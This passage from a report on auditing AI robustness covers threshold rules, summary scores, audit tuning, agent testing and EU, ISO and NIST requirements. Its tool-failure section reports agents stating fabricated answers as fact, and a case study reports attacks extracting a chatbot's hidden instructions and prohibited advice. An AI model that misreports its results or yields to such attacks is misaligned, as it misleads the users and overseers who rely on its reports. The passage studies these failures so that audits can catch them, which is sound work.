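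The rule holds developers to their own claims, but it also gives them a reason to claim less. A developer who claimed 0.90 instead of 0.93 would face a threshold of only 0.85. Raising the tolerated loss to 0.08 would have the same effect. Below 0.85 the floor applies, so who chooses the floor, and from which benchmark, matters a great deal.

Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the floor and the tolerated loss currently rest on expert judgement. Their software records each value with its source, so an assessor can dispute it. The choice of attacks is also a judgement, and an easier set raises every score. Using one threshold for different harms is another judgement. In one of their case studies, attacks on a financial advice chatbot extracted its hidden instructions 23% of the time and obtained prohibited advice 8% of the time. Paul and Nandy count both results as failures. With a threshold of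 0.88 for each, the chatbot would fail on hidden instructions but pass on prohibited advice, which is probably the more harmful of the two.

The rule also compares the threshold with the measured pass rate, without allowing for sampling error. A system that withstands 178 of 200 attacks scores 89% and passes a threshold of 88%. If those attacks were a random sample of the attacks it will face, its true pass rate could plausibly be as low as about 85%. An auditor who presumes non-compliance should compare the threshold with that lower limit.

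### One score or several

An audit usually produces several results, but people who have to act on them often want one number. The two models in this table have the same average on AI Qualify's three criteria.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the intended problem | 95 | 72 |
| Stable when features change | 90 | 70 |
| Withstands edge cases | 25 | 68 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

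If the minimum acceptable score on each criterion is 60, model A fails and model B passes. Averaging the scores hides this difference because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. High accuracy on honest applications does not make a fraud model any safer if an applicant can easily fool it.

Giving edge cases more weight doesn't solve this. They would need nearly half of the weight to bring model A's overall score below 60. But if they had half and the other two scores had a quarter each, a model that scored 95 on edge cases and 20 and 90 on the others would get 75 overall, even though it barely solved the intended problem.

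Setting a minimum score for each criterion prevents such trade-offs, but if the minimum is 60, a model that scores 59 fails, while models that score 60 and 95 both pass. With many criteria, a good model is also likely to miss one by chance. Reporting every result separately avoids both problems and leaves the decision to the reader. This works for three results, but Paul and Nandy's software checks 43 criteria, and few managers could weigh 43 results without some rule for combining them.

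A summary score is still useful for ranking models or successive versions of one model, which is its main purpose in AI Qualify. A weighted average can also have a precise meaning if it combines failure rates and weights each by how often its condition occurs. Levy and Perl combine the risks of glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise this way to get the expected failure rate across all driving.

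Even a meaningful average can hide an unacceptable result. Wiesbrock describes a system that must detect people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and two in 100 million dark-skinned people. If the groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to apply to each group.

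The best approach is to require a minimum on every criterion that matters for safety, then use a summary score to rank the models that pass. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues do something similar with age checks. They set the software's cut-off so that it catches every under-age person in the test set, then compare systems by how many adults each one lets through without a manual check. In a simulation with 60 young people, the cut-off had to be an estimated age of 23.4, and 82% of adults got through. The shop can see how many adults it would have to check manually to meet the regulator's requirement, and the two don't have to agree on how to weigh those checks against selling alcohol to a child.

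### Tuning a model to the audit

Developers who know the test can build a model that passes it but is no more robust. This often happens without any intent to cheat, when a team trains many versions, runs the audit's tests on each, and submits the one with the best results.

In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) measured how much this kind of selection can mislead. He simulated researchers who try a number of trading strategies on random price changes, where no strategy can work, and keep the one with the strongest result. The table shows how often that result looked statistically significant. It also shows how strong the chosen strategy's results were on average, both on the data used to choose it and on fresh data. Values above 1.96 count as significant.

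| Strategies tried | Looked significant | Strength on original data | Strength on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 40.2% | 1.90 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 2.79 | 0.82 |

Even when every strategy was worthless, a researcher who tried 100 was almost certain to find one that looked good, but its advantage disappeared on fresh data. Trying many strategies inflates the best result less when the strategies are similar. When 500 strategies were built from ten underlying patterns, the best one looked only as strong as the best of ten independent strategies. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions of a model the developer tried and how different they were.

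Nikolopoulos proposes auditing the whole procedure that produces a trading strategy. The auditor runs it in five artificial markets that contain no real opportunity for profit, each designed to expose a different mistake. One adds the small price movements that occur as trades alternate between buying and selling prices, which a badly timed strategy can treat as a pattern. The procedure fails if it finds convincing profits in any of them. Nikolopoulos recognises that developers could tune a procedure to this audit too, and recommends several precautions.

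- The developer fixes the whole procedure before the audit begins.
- The auditor varies the random seeds and reports how much the results depend on them.
- The auditor holds back some test environments that the developer has never seen.
- The auditor draws the settings of each environment from a range. The developer can practise on one published set of draws, but the verdict depends on another set that stays private.

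The same precautions would suit the weld inspection model. If the developer knows that the audit uses noise levels 5, 10 and 15, training on those levels will improve the score, perhaps without helping at level 12. The auditor could instead announce that noise will range from 0 to 15, draw the levels at random after the developer has submitted the model, and include a type of blur that the developer hasn't used in training. The robustness claim must still cover that blur, or the model could fail the audit over something it was never supposed to tolerate.

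Nessler and colleagues go further and reject fixed test sets for certification. They argue that once a test set has commercial value, nobody can rule out that information about it has reached the people training the models. They want auditors to draw new test data after training. This is the safest remedy and the most expensive, since an auditor who needs 30,000 clean tests would have to collect and label 30,000 new examples for every model.

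Keeping the final settings private also makes an audit harder to check. Nikolopoulos wants auditors to publish their code and seeds so that others can repeat the work. To allow this, the auditor can publish the settings after the verdict and draw new ones for the next model.

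## How are language models and AI agents audited for robustness?

A language model reads text, called a prompt, and writes text in reply. An AI agent is a language model that can also use software tools, such as a database or a web browser, over many steps. Suppose the lender introduces an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and moves payment dates. A message has no income field that an auditor could change by 5%. Many replies would be acceptable, so the auditor can't compare each one with a single right answer. The same message can also lead to a correct date change one day and a wrong one the next, even though nobody has altered the agent.

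The three criteria still apply, but the auditor has to restate them.

| Criterion | Loan classifier | Customer service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the intended problem | Its errors cost little | The account ends up as the customer and the lender's rules require |
| Stable when inputs change | Small errors in the features change few decisions | Rewording, reformatting or repeating a request doesn't change the result |
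| Withstands edge cases | It copes with rare applicants and manipulation | Irrelevant text, broken tools and malicious messages don't cause a wrong action |

When an agent changes records, the auditor can often check the records and ignore the agent's wording. The benchmark τ-bench, which simulates a customer service desk, compares the final database with the correct one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. It ran every task five times and also tested the models with reworded requests, reformatted data and failing tools.

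### Rewording the request

To test whether wording affects an agent's results, an auditor writes several versions of each request, checks that they all have the same correct result, runs the agent on every version and counts the results that change. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) automated these steps in *The Wording Effect*. One language model reworded each problem, another discarded versions that no longer had the same answer, and a third graded the replies. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. One model, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% of them in at least one version and 38.2% in every version.

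The 38.2% partly reflects the number of rewordings. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all 20 only 36% of the time. The share of correct answers that become wrong under each kind of rewording is more informative. Across all the models, it ranged from 11.7% for added spaces to 48.9% for splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions. An auditor still needs several rewordings per problem. Testing one rewording revealed only 30% of the problems whose result changed under the full set, while five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%.

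Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than wording. Thakur and colleagues ran each version once, with the model's randomness setting, called temperature, at zero. They assumed this removed chance variation, but it often doesn't. An auditor can check by running the original wording as many times as there are rewordings and counting how many results change.

The rewordings may also be faulty. One problem gives the thickness of four books and asks for the total. Phi-4 replied to a reworded version that it didn't have enough information, and Thakur and colleagues counted this as an error. But the paper's excerpt of that version doesn't give the thickness of any book. If the full version left out the figures too, Phi-4 was right. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the automatic checks with human judgement. An auditor who uses this method should therefore read a sample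 of the rewordings, starting with those that turned the most correct answers into wrong ones.

Rabanser and colleagues used five rewordings per task, with the typing errors and abbreviations of real users, and calculated

prompt robustness = min( accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on original requests, 1 ).

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90 (72/80). Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores between 0.76 and 0.96 for the 15 agents. Like accuracy in the tests of feature stability, this ratio doesn't reflect changes that cancel out, so an auditor should also report how many results changed in each direction.

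Formatting also matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an early finding that changes in prompt format moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. The typical effect can be much smaller than the worst case. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread in accuracy was 56 points, but the median was 6.4. In the Princeton tests, which renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times, agents kept between 82% and 100% of their accuracy.

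To test the effect of irrelevant context, the auditor adds unrelated text to the request, such as a paragraph about the customer's holiday, and checks that the agent still moves the right payment. There is less evidence on this kind of change. Rabanser and colleagues include irrelevant text only in their most severe setting, and their published scores come from the medium setting. Thakur and colleagues found that rewordings that more than doubled a problem's length made 34.7% of correct answers wrong, compared with 19.6% for rewordings that kept the length about the same. The longer rewordings changed more than the length, so the extra text may not be the cause.

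### Repeating the same run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on 500 programming tasks, ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, surrounding software and temperature. The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because computers can round numbers differently depending on how they group requests. A tiny rounding difference can change one word and then every later step. In one pair of runs, the agent's first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. The agent then searched a single file in one run and put its correction in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

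A single run is therefore weak evidence of a small improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

Repeating a test also shows whether customers can depend on the agent. If it has a 90% chance of moving a payment date correctly and each attempt is independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. This calculation is right for one request with a known success rate, but it can be badly wrong when 90% is an average over different requests.

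| How the agent reaches an average of 90% | Chance that one request, picked at random, succeeds eight times running |
|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 90% of the time | 43% |
| Half always succeed and half succeed 80% of the time | 58% |
| Nine in ten always succeed and one in ten always fails | 90% |

Repeated attempts at the same request are equally difficult, so success on one makes success on another more likely. Outcomes can also be linked in other ways, such as by a tool that is down all morning. The 43% does apply to a customer who makes eight different requests, each drawn at random, if nothing else links their outcomes.

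Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain how to estimate the chance of k successes in a row, a measure called pass^k. The auditor calculates it for each task and then averages over the tasks:

pass^k = average of C(s, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of runs of a task, s is the number that succeeded, and C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from s. If nine of ten runs succeed, half of the possible selections of five include the failure, so the estimate for five successes is 50%. Calculating 0.9⁵ gives 59%, a method that is too high on average. The difference from simple multiplication was much larger for the coding agent Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of tasks on an average run. If all its attempts had been independent, it would have solved only 10% of tasks five times out of five. The actual figure was 49.1%.

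For the same reason, 400 runs spread across 20 tasks are much weaker evidence than one run each of 400 tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, treating every run as a separate task gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3. More runs would make the result for those 20 tasks more precise, but would provide no information about requests that the test left out. The sample sizes needed to rule out a failure rate therefore refer to separate requests.

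Rabanser and colleagues also give each task a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The agents' averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent was right only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 because it failed so regularly, so this score is of little use without the accuracy. Across models released from early 2024 to May 2026, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly.

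### Making tools fail

An auditor can test how an agent handles a tool failure by recording a normal run, altering one of the tool's responses and running the agent again. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that replays the recorded responses for as long as the agent makes the same requests, which helps to isolate the effect of the fault. In tests of five agents on 120 scenarios, the best agent passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, meaning that the agent confidently used wrong data.

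The right response depends on whether the task is still possible. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates cases where the agent can try again, cases where it has to use another tool, and cases where it can't complete the task. In the last case, the lender's agent should tell the customer that it couldn't move the payment. A test that counts only completed tasks would mark both this answer and a false confirmation as failures.

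Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) count honest failures separately in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files and databases, introduced nine kinds of fault and graded 2,100 runs.

| Agent | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
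| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about equally often, but Haiku gave over three times as many false answers. For a lender, the difference in false answers could matter more than the difference in accuracy. None of the four models is among the strongest current ones, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models.

When a tool refused access, agents usually admitted failure and gave false answers in 15.3% of runs. When it returned only part of the data, they gave false answers in 38.3% of runs. One agent added up half the rows of a sales file and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced false answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help with partial data, because an agent can follow that instruction and still miss that data is missing. The lender should therefore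 test truncated account records as well as error messages.

The Princeton results look far more reassuring, but the test was milder than its fault rate suggests. With faults in 20% of tool calls, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. According to the published pseudocode, however, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. A call therefore fails for good with probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, and an agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of meeting at least one lasting failure. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), which rejected 10% of calls at random, found a noticeable loss of performance at every level of difficulty. An audit report should give the rate of failures that reach the agent.

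The auditor also has to confirm that each fault had an effect, because runs where it didn't make an agent look more robust than it is. Kaynar and colleagues found that in 118 of their 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84 runs, the fault meant to return partial data changed nothing.

### Errors in grading

If a result can't be checked against the database, people or another language model have to grade it. Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct results and 20% of incorrect ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time then scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 65%. The better agent's score is too low and the worse agent's is too high, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 22.5.

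An auditor who knows both rates can reverse the calculation:

true success rate = (measured rate − pass rate for bad replies) / (pass rate for good replies − pass rate for bad replies).

For the better agent, this is (87.5 − 20) / (95 − 20), or 90%. To estimate the two rates, the auditor needs a sample of replies that careful human graders have marked, and the result must account for the uncertainty from that sample. In one comparison in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a grader was substantially biased, and the uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value.

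Simpler questions produce more consistent grades. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort runs into detailed types of failure, the models agreed on 67% of the runs. When they asked only whether each answer was correct, false or an honest failure, and supplied the right answer, agreement rose to 94%. Agreement doesn't prove that either grader is right, so a person should still check some of the grades. Grading models can also be sensitive to the wording of their instructions, so an auditor should settle the wording before the test and keep it the same throughout. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies this sensitivity.

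Answer keys and test software can contain errors too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. While checking its GAIA tests, the Princeton team found that agents could read the answers in a stored file or find them on public websites, which would have inflated their scores. Every task with a certain type of spreadsheet also failed because a software component was missing. The team fixed these faults, along with an error in its consistency formula that had scored every task with mixed results as zero. Outside readers had reported the formula error, which is a good reason to publish an audit's code.

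### Malicious prompts

An auditor can measure how many malicious prompts a system withstands and apply Paul and Nandy's threshold rule to the result. The auditor should also state how many attempts the robustness claim allows an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts share the same target and often the same method, so they may not be independent, and an auditor should measure the success rate over repeated attempts as well as calculate it.

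The measured rate covers only the attacks in the test. Red teaming, in which people search for new ways to make a system fail, may find attacks the test missed. The Princeton reliability scores exclude deliberate attacks, so a high score is not evidence that a system resists them.

### When someone else runs the model

The lender's agent probably depends on a model that another company hosts and can change after the audit. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from published research and then surveyed 128 practitioners, who added only one more, about external components.

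Changing the software around a model can matter as much as changing the model. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one set of agent software and 34.9% with another. Paul and Nandy give the example of a financial advice chatbot whose developers update the documents it searches. Its rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9%, but nobody reassesses it because the model hasn't changed.

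The report therefore has to identify everything that could alter the result.

| Component | What the report should fix or record |
|---|---|
| Hosted model | Provider, exact version and dates of the tests |
| Prompts and settings | Full standing instructions, temperature and limits on length or steps |
| Tools and agent software | Version of each, and the rules for retrying a failed call |
| Searchable documents | A dated copy, or a digital fingerprint that reveals any change |
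| Tests | Requests, rewordings, faults, number of runs and method of averaging |
| Grader | Model version and instructions, or the guidance for human graders |

Auditors cannot control some settings. Rabanser and colleagues could not set the temperature of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so they kept the providers' defaults. A provider could change such a default without changing the model's name.

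The lender should ask the provider to keep the audited version available and to announce changes, and should decide in advance which changes require new tests. Paul and Nandy propose automated tests within four hours of a minor change, a human review within 48 hours of a more serious one, and a full reassessment if the system gains a new capability. The lender can also rerun a fixed set of requests every week to look for unannounced changes. These reruns will catch a sharp decline but may miss a small one, since even a run of 500 tasks can't reliably reveal a two-point drop. If the provider withdraws the audited version, the lender needs a new verdict on the replacement.

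## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union will soon legally require some models to be robust. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the lender's loan model, but not systems that detect financial fraud, such as a model that only screens card payments.

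### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contains no metric or threshold. The Commission must encourage other organisations to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article sets no deadline.

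Until these exist, the provider decides what is appropriate. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. The lender might promise 88% accuracy when incomes are wrong by up to 5%. Another could promise 80% accuracy when incomes are wrong by up to 2%. An auditor could not tell from Article 15 whether either promise is enough.

The article deals with errors and attacks separately. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans count towards this, so a provider can meet part of the requirement without changing the model. For example, the lender could send an application to staff whenever the income figure is missing. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" is a stricter standard than an "appropriate" level. The two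 requirements can conflict, because making a model more robust sometimes makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Systems that keep learning in use must also control feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect its later training data. For example, a lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it approves them. If its model wrongly refuses self-employed people and then retrains on approved loans, the model gets little new data to correct the mistake.

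Article 15 covers attacks under cybersecurity. Its examples include data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples, so the law treats much of what researchers call adversarial robustness as cybersecurity. This matters because, under a provision added in July 2026, a system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provision doesn't extend to accuracy or robustness. An auditor should also check what evidence supports the security declaration, since encryption and passwords don't stop an applicant from entering a false income.

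Providers must declare their systems' accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a robustness claim, and an auditor can hold the provider to the stated level.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. Article 55, which applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity but has no general robustness requirement. The lender therefore can't assume that the company behind its customer service agent had to test how the model handles reworded requests.

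### Who assesses conformity

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets Article 15 and the Act's other requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends mainly on why the system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and Annex I lists EU product laws in two groups, Sections A and B.

| Type of system | Example | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
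|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, point 1 | Identifying people in a crowd by their faces | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Loan model | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A | Safety component of a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B | Safety component of a car | Depends on the law for that sector | Depends on the law for that sector |

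A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products independently. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements.

The lender would therefore assess its own model and, like an internal auditor, would have an interest in the result. The European Commission's *Article 43* page confirms that no notified body takes part for points 2 to 8, which also cover education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

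Some companies can assess their own systems only if certain standards exist. A provider of face recognition can do so only if there is a harmonised standard or an equivalent specification from the Commission. Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, those standards or specifications must now cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness. Without a robustness standard, a manufacturer could therefore have to pay for an outside assessment even if standards covered everything else.

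Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that this reliance on product law takes too little account of risks specific to AI. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees private assessment organisations. An AI component of a product in Section A is high-risk only if the law on that product already requires an outside assessment. If a manufacturer adds an unreliable model to a product that needs no such assessment, the model might escape Article 15 even if its failures are dangerous. Jacobs and colleagues also question whether procedures designed for other products suit AI. Critics of outside assessment object that notified bodies have contracts with the companies they assess.

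Section B covers vehicles, so Article 15 doesn't directly apply to the automatic braking system in Levy and Perl's example. Laws for Section B sectors are due to adopt matching requirements. In 2026 the EU moved machinery into Section B, and equivalent rules for machines must apply by 2 August 2028. A weld inspection model built into a factory machine might come under those rules, but it isn't a safety component if it only checks quality and its failure wouldn't endanger anyone.

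A provider must repeat the assessment after substantially modifying a system. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. This exemption is another reason for the robustness claim to cover the updating process.

### Dates and fines

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The main reasons given in its recitals are delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities.

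Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, Article 15 would not apply to a loan model that a lender put into service in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. If retraining counts, the exemption gives lenders a reason not to retrain a model that is becoming less accurate. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a prison service's tool for predicting reoffending, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

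A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for slightly larger ones that the Act calls "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, and a small lender with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, authorities should consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A dated audit report that used a criterion fixed in advance would help a provider show that it took care, even if the model later failed.

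### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of methods. As Tamponi and colleagues describe it, statistical methods measure how far performance drops from its level on unaltered data, formal methods provide mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. The typical workflow in Part 1, from setting robustness goals to deciding whether the model has met them, is nearly the same as AESIA's six steps for companies.

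Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods. It describes four kinds of property that an auditor might try to prove.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same across a range of inputs? | No income error of up to 5% changes an applicant's decision |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary as the inputs change? | The same error moves the predicted chance of default by at most two percentage points |
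| Relevance | How much does each input affect the output? | The verdict on a weld depends more on the pixels that show the weld than on the background |
| Reachability | Can a series of decisions lead to a particular state? | From any speed up to 50 km/h, a braking system never lets the car hit an obstacle 40 metres ahead |

A decision can be stable even when the prediction behind it is quite sensitive to errors in the data. Suppose the lender refuses applicants whose predicted chance of default is above 40%, and an income error can move one applicant's predicted chance from 30% to 37%. The error doesn't change the decision, but the change in the prediction would matter if the lender also used it to set the interest rate.

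A proof of relevance could expose the pneumonia model's reliance on hooks at the edges of X-rays, a flaw that a proof of stability might miss. Reachability is usually the hardest to prove because each decision affects the next input. The verifier has to work out every situation the car could be in after the first decision, then after the second, and so on. If its bounds are slightly loose at each step, the errors accumulate, and the bounds can soon include crashes that could never happen.

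Part 3 covers statistical methods, which most auditors rely on. The 16-page draft explains how to select, apply and manage these methods. ISO sent it to members for comment and a vote in early 2026. In June, ISO listed the vote as closed and the standard as still under development. After such a vote, the committee deals with members' comments before ISO publishes the standard or holds a final vote.

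The series covers only neural networks, which limits its use to the lender because many loan models are logistic regressions or boosted trees. An auditor could apply the methods to those models, but could not present the result as an assessment under the standard.

### The European standards

An ISO document doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, even if Europe adopts it. Harmonised standards are written mainly by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, which accepted the Commission's request in May 2023. Their deadline was 30 April 2025. Tamponi and colleagues reported later that year that the two bodies expected to finish in early 2026, but in July 2026 legislators postponed the Act's requirements because the standards were still late.

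Robustness belongs to the draft series prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", but it is unclear which part will cover it. Part 2 is titled "Accuracy and robustness" in some public listings and "Transparency" in others. The standards bodies opened a separate part on accuracy in August 2026, so they may be dividing the original parts into smaller ones. A contract that requires compliance with "prEN 18229-2" could therefore refer to a standard that doesn't cover robustness. Until the final version appears, a contract should give the draft's title and date as well as its number.

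### General or sector standards

The bigger dispute is about how specific these standards should be. Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards leave too much to the provider. The changes a model must withstand depend on its use, data and type. A system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, radiation doses and patient sizes, none of which matters for a lender's model. A standard that covers both systems can require the provider to choose relevant tests but can't specify which ones. Providers may then choose tests that their systems already pass and comply only superficially.

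They also point to the Commission's own request, which calls for verifiable technical specifications and, where relevant, standards for particular sectors and uses. At a minimum, a standard should offer a range of technical options with guidance on choosing between them. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can do this alone.

In a 2024 report, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, recommended a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific additions only when strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are more efficient to write and maintain. General rules also cover systems that no sector has planned for, and a supplier that sells one document reader to hospitals and banks doesn't have to reconcile two sets of definitions. The delays strengthen the case for general rules, since bodies that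 were late with a few general standards would probably take longer to write dozens of specialised ones.

But the Joint Research Centre also wanted the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues think it is barely feasible for requirements to be both general and this prescriptive. They are probably right about thresholds, because no single accuracy limit could suit both a loan model and a cancer detector. A general standard could still require every provider to specify all four parts of a robustness claim before testing, which would prevent some of the arbitrary choices without sector-specific rules.

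Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system that would keep the general standards to define shared principles and terms. Below them, each sector would have its own standards, listing the disturbances its systems may face, their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would maintain a public repository linking these risks to suitable tests and benchmarks. Providers could add new methods and report their experience, so the guidance could change faster than a formal standard.

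For the lender, the middle layer might list misreported income, missing credit histories and recessions, and the repository might recommend a test for each. The proposal is untested, and it gives providers a way to promote tests that suit their own products. Tamponi and colleagues limit this risk by making providers' contributions informative only. They agree that providers need guidance on pass marks but say less about who would set them.

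EU legislators have recently moved partly towards sector rules. The Omnibus moves machinery to those rules and requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it can limit the AI Act's requirements because a product law already gives equal protection. The Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together.

### Turning duties into checks

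Other researchers have tried to make the Act usable without waiting for the standards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's duties into smaller requirements and matches each with checks from existing standards, audit manuals and research. Each check is either a test, which observes how a system behaves, or a control, which examines processes and safeguards. The paper lists seven checks for Article 15.

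| Check | Type | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Test | Whether someone has exposed the system to extreme loads or edge cases |
| Drift detection | Test | Whether anyone monitors changes in the data and their effects |
| Fault injection | Test | Whether someone has caused controlled failures in realistic conditions |
| Fail-over | Control | Whether spare components can take over |
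| Red teaming | Test | Whether people have attacked the system to find weaknesses |
| Human fallback | Control | Whether a person can take control after a failure |
| Calibration | Test | Whether the model's confidence matches its performance |

This list is much easier to work with than "an appropriate level". It also covers safeguards outside the model, such as a fail-over system or a human fallback, which can prevent harm when the model is wrong. But most of the checks only establish whether an activity took place or a safeguard exists. None has a pass mark, so a lender could tick the first box even if its model performed terribly in stress tests.

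The list also lacks a direct test of feature stability. An auditor could complete all seven checks without learning how the loan model responds to a 5% error in income. Buscemi and colleagues say their mapping is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so an auditor can add such a test and a threshold. They are trying the mapping on a system the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks.

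### The American framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) covers many of the same topics but is voluntary. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", developers should show that a system is valid and reliable, document the conditions beyond which its results may not hold, and check that it can fail safely. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, so the framework has no robustness threshold either.

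Buscemi and colleagues point out that NIST's framework doesn't follow the EU's legal duties. A lender operating in both the US and the EU could use the same robustness tests for each, but following the framework would not create a presumption that the lender complies with Article 15. In the EU, it would also need to complete a conformity assessment and declare its model's accuracy and robustness in the instructions for use. NIST could not fine a lender for ignoring the framework's advice on measurement, although other American laws and banking rules might still apply.

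## How does auditing compare with other ways of assuring a model?

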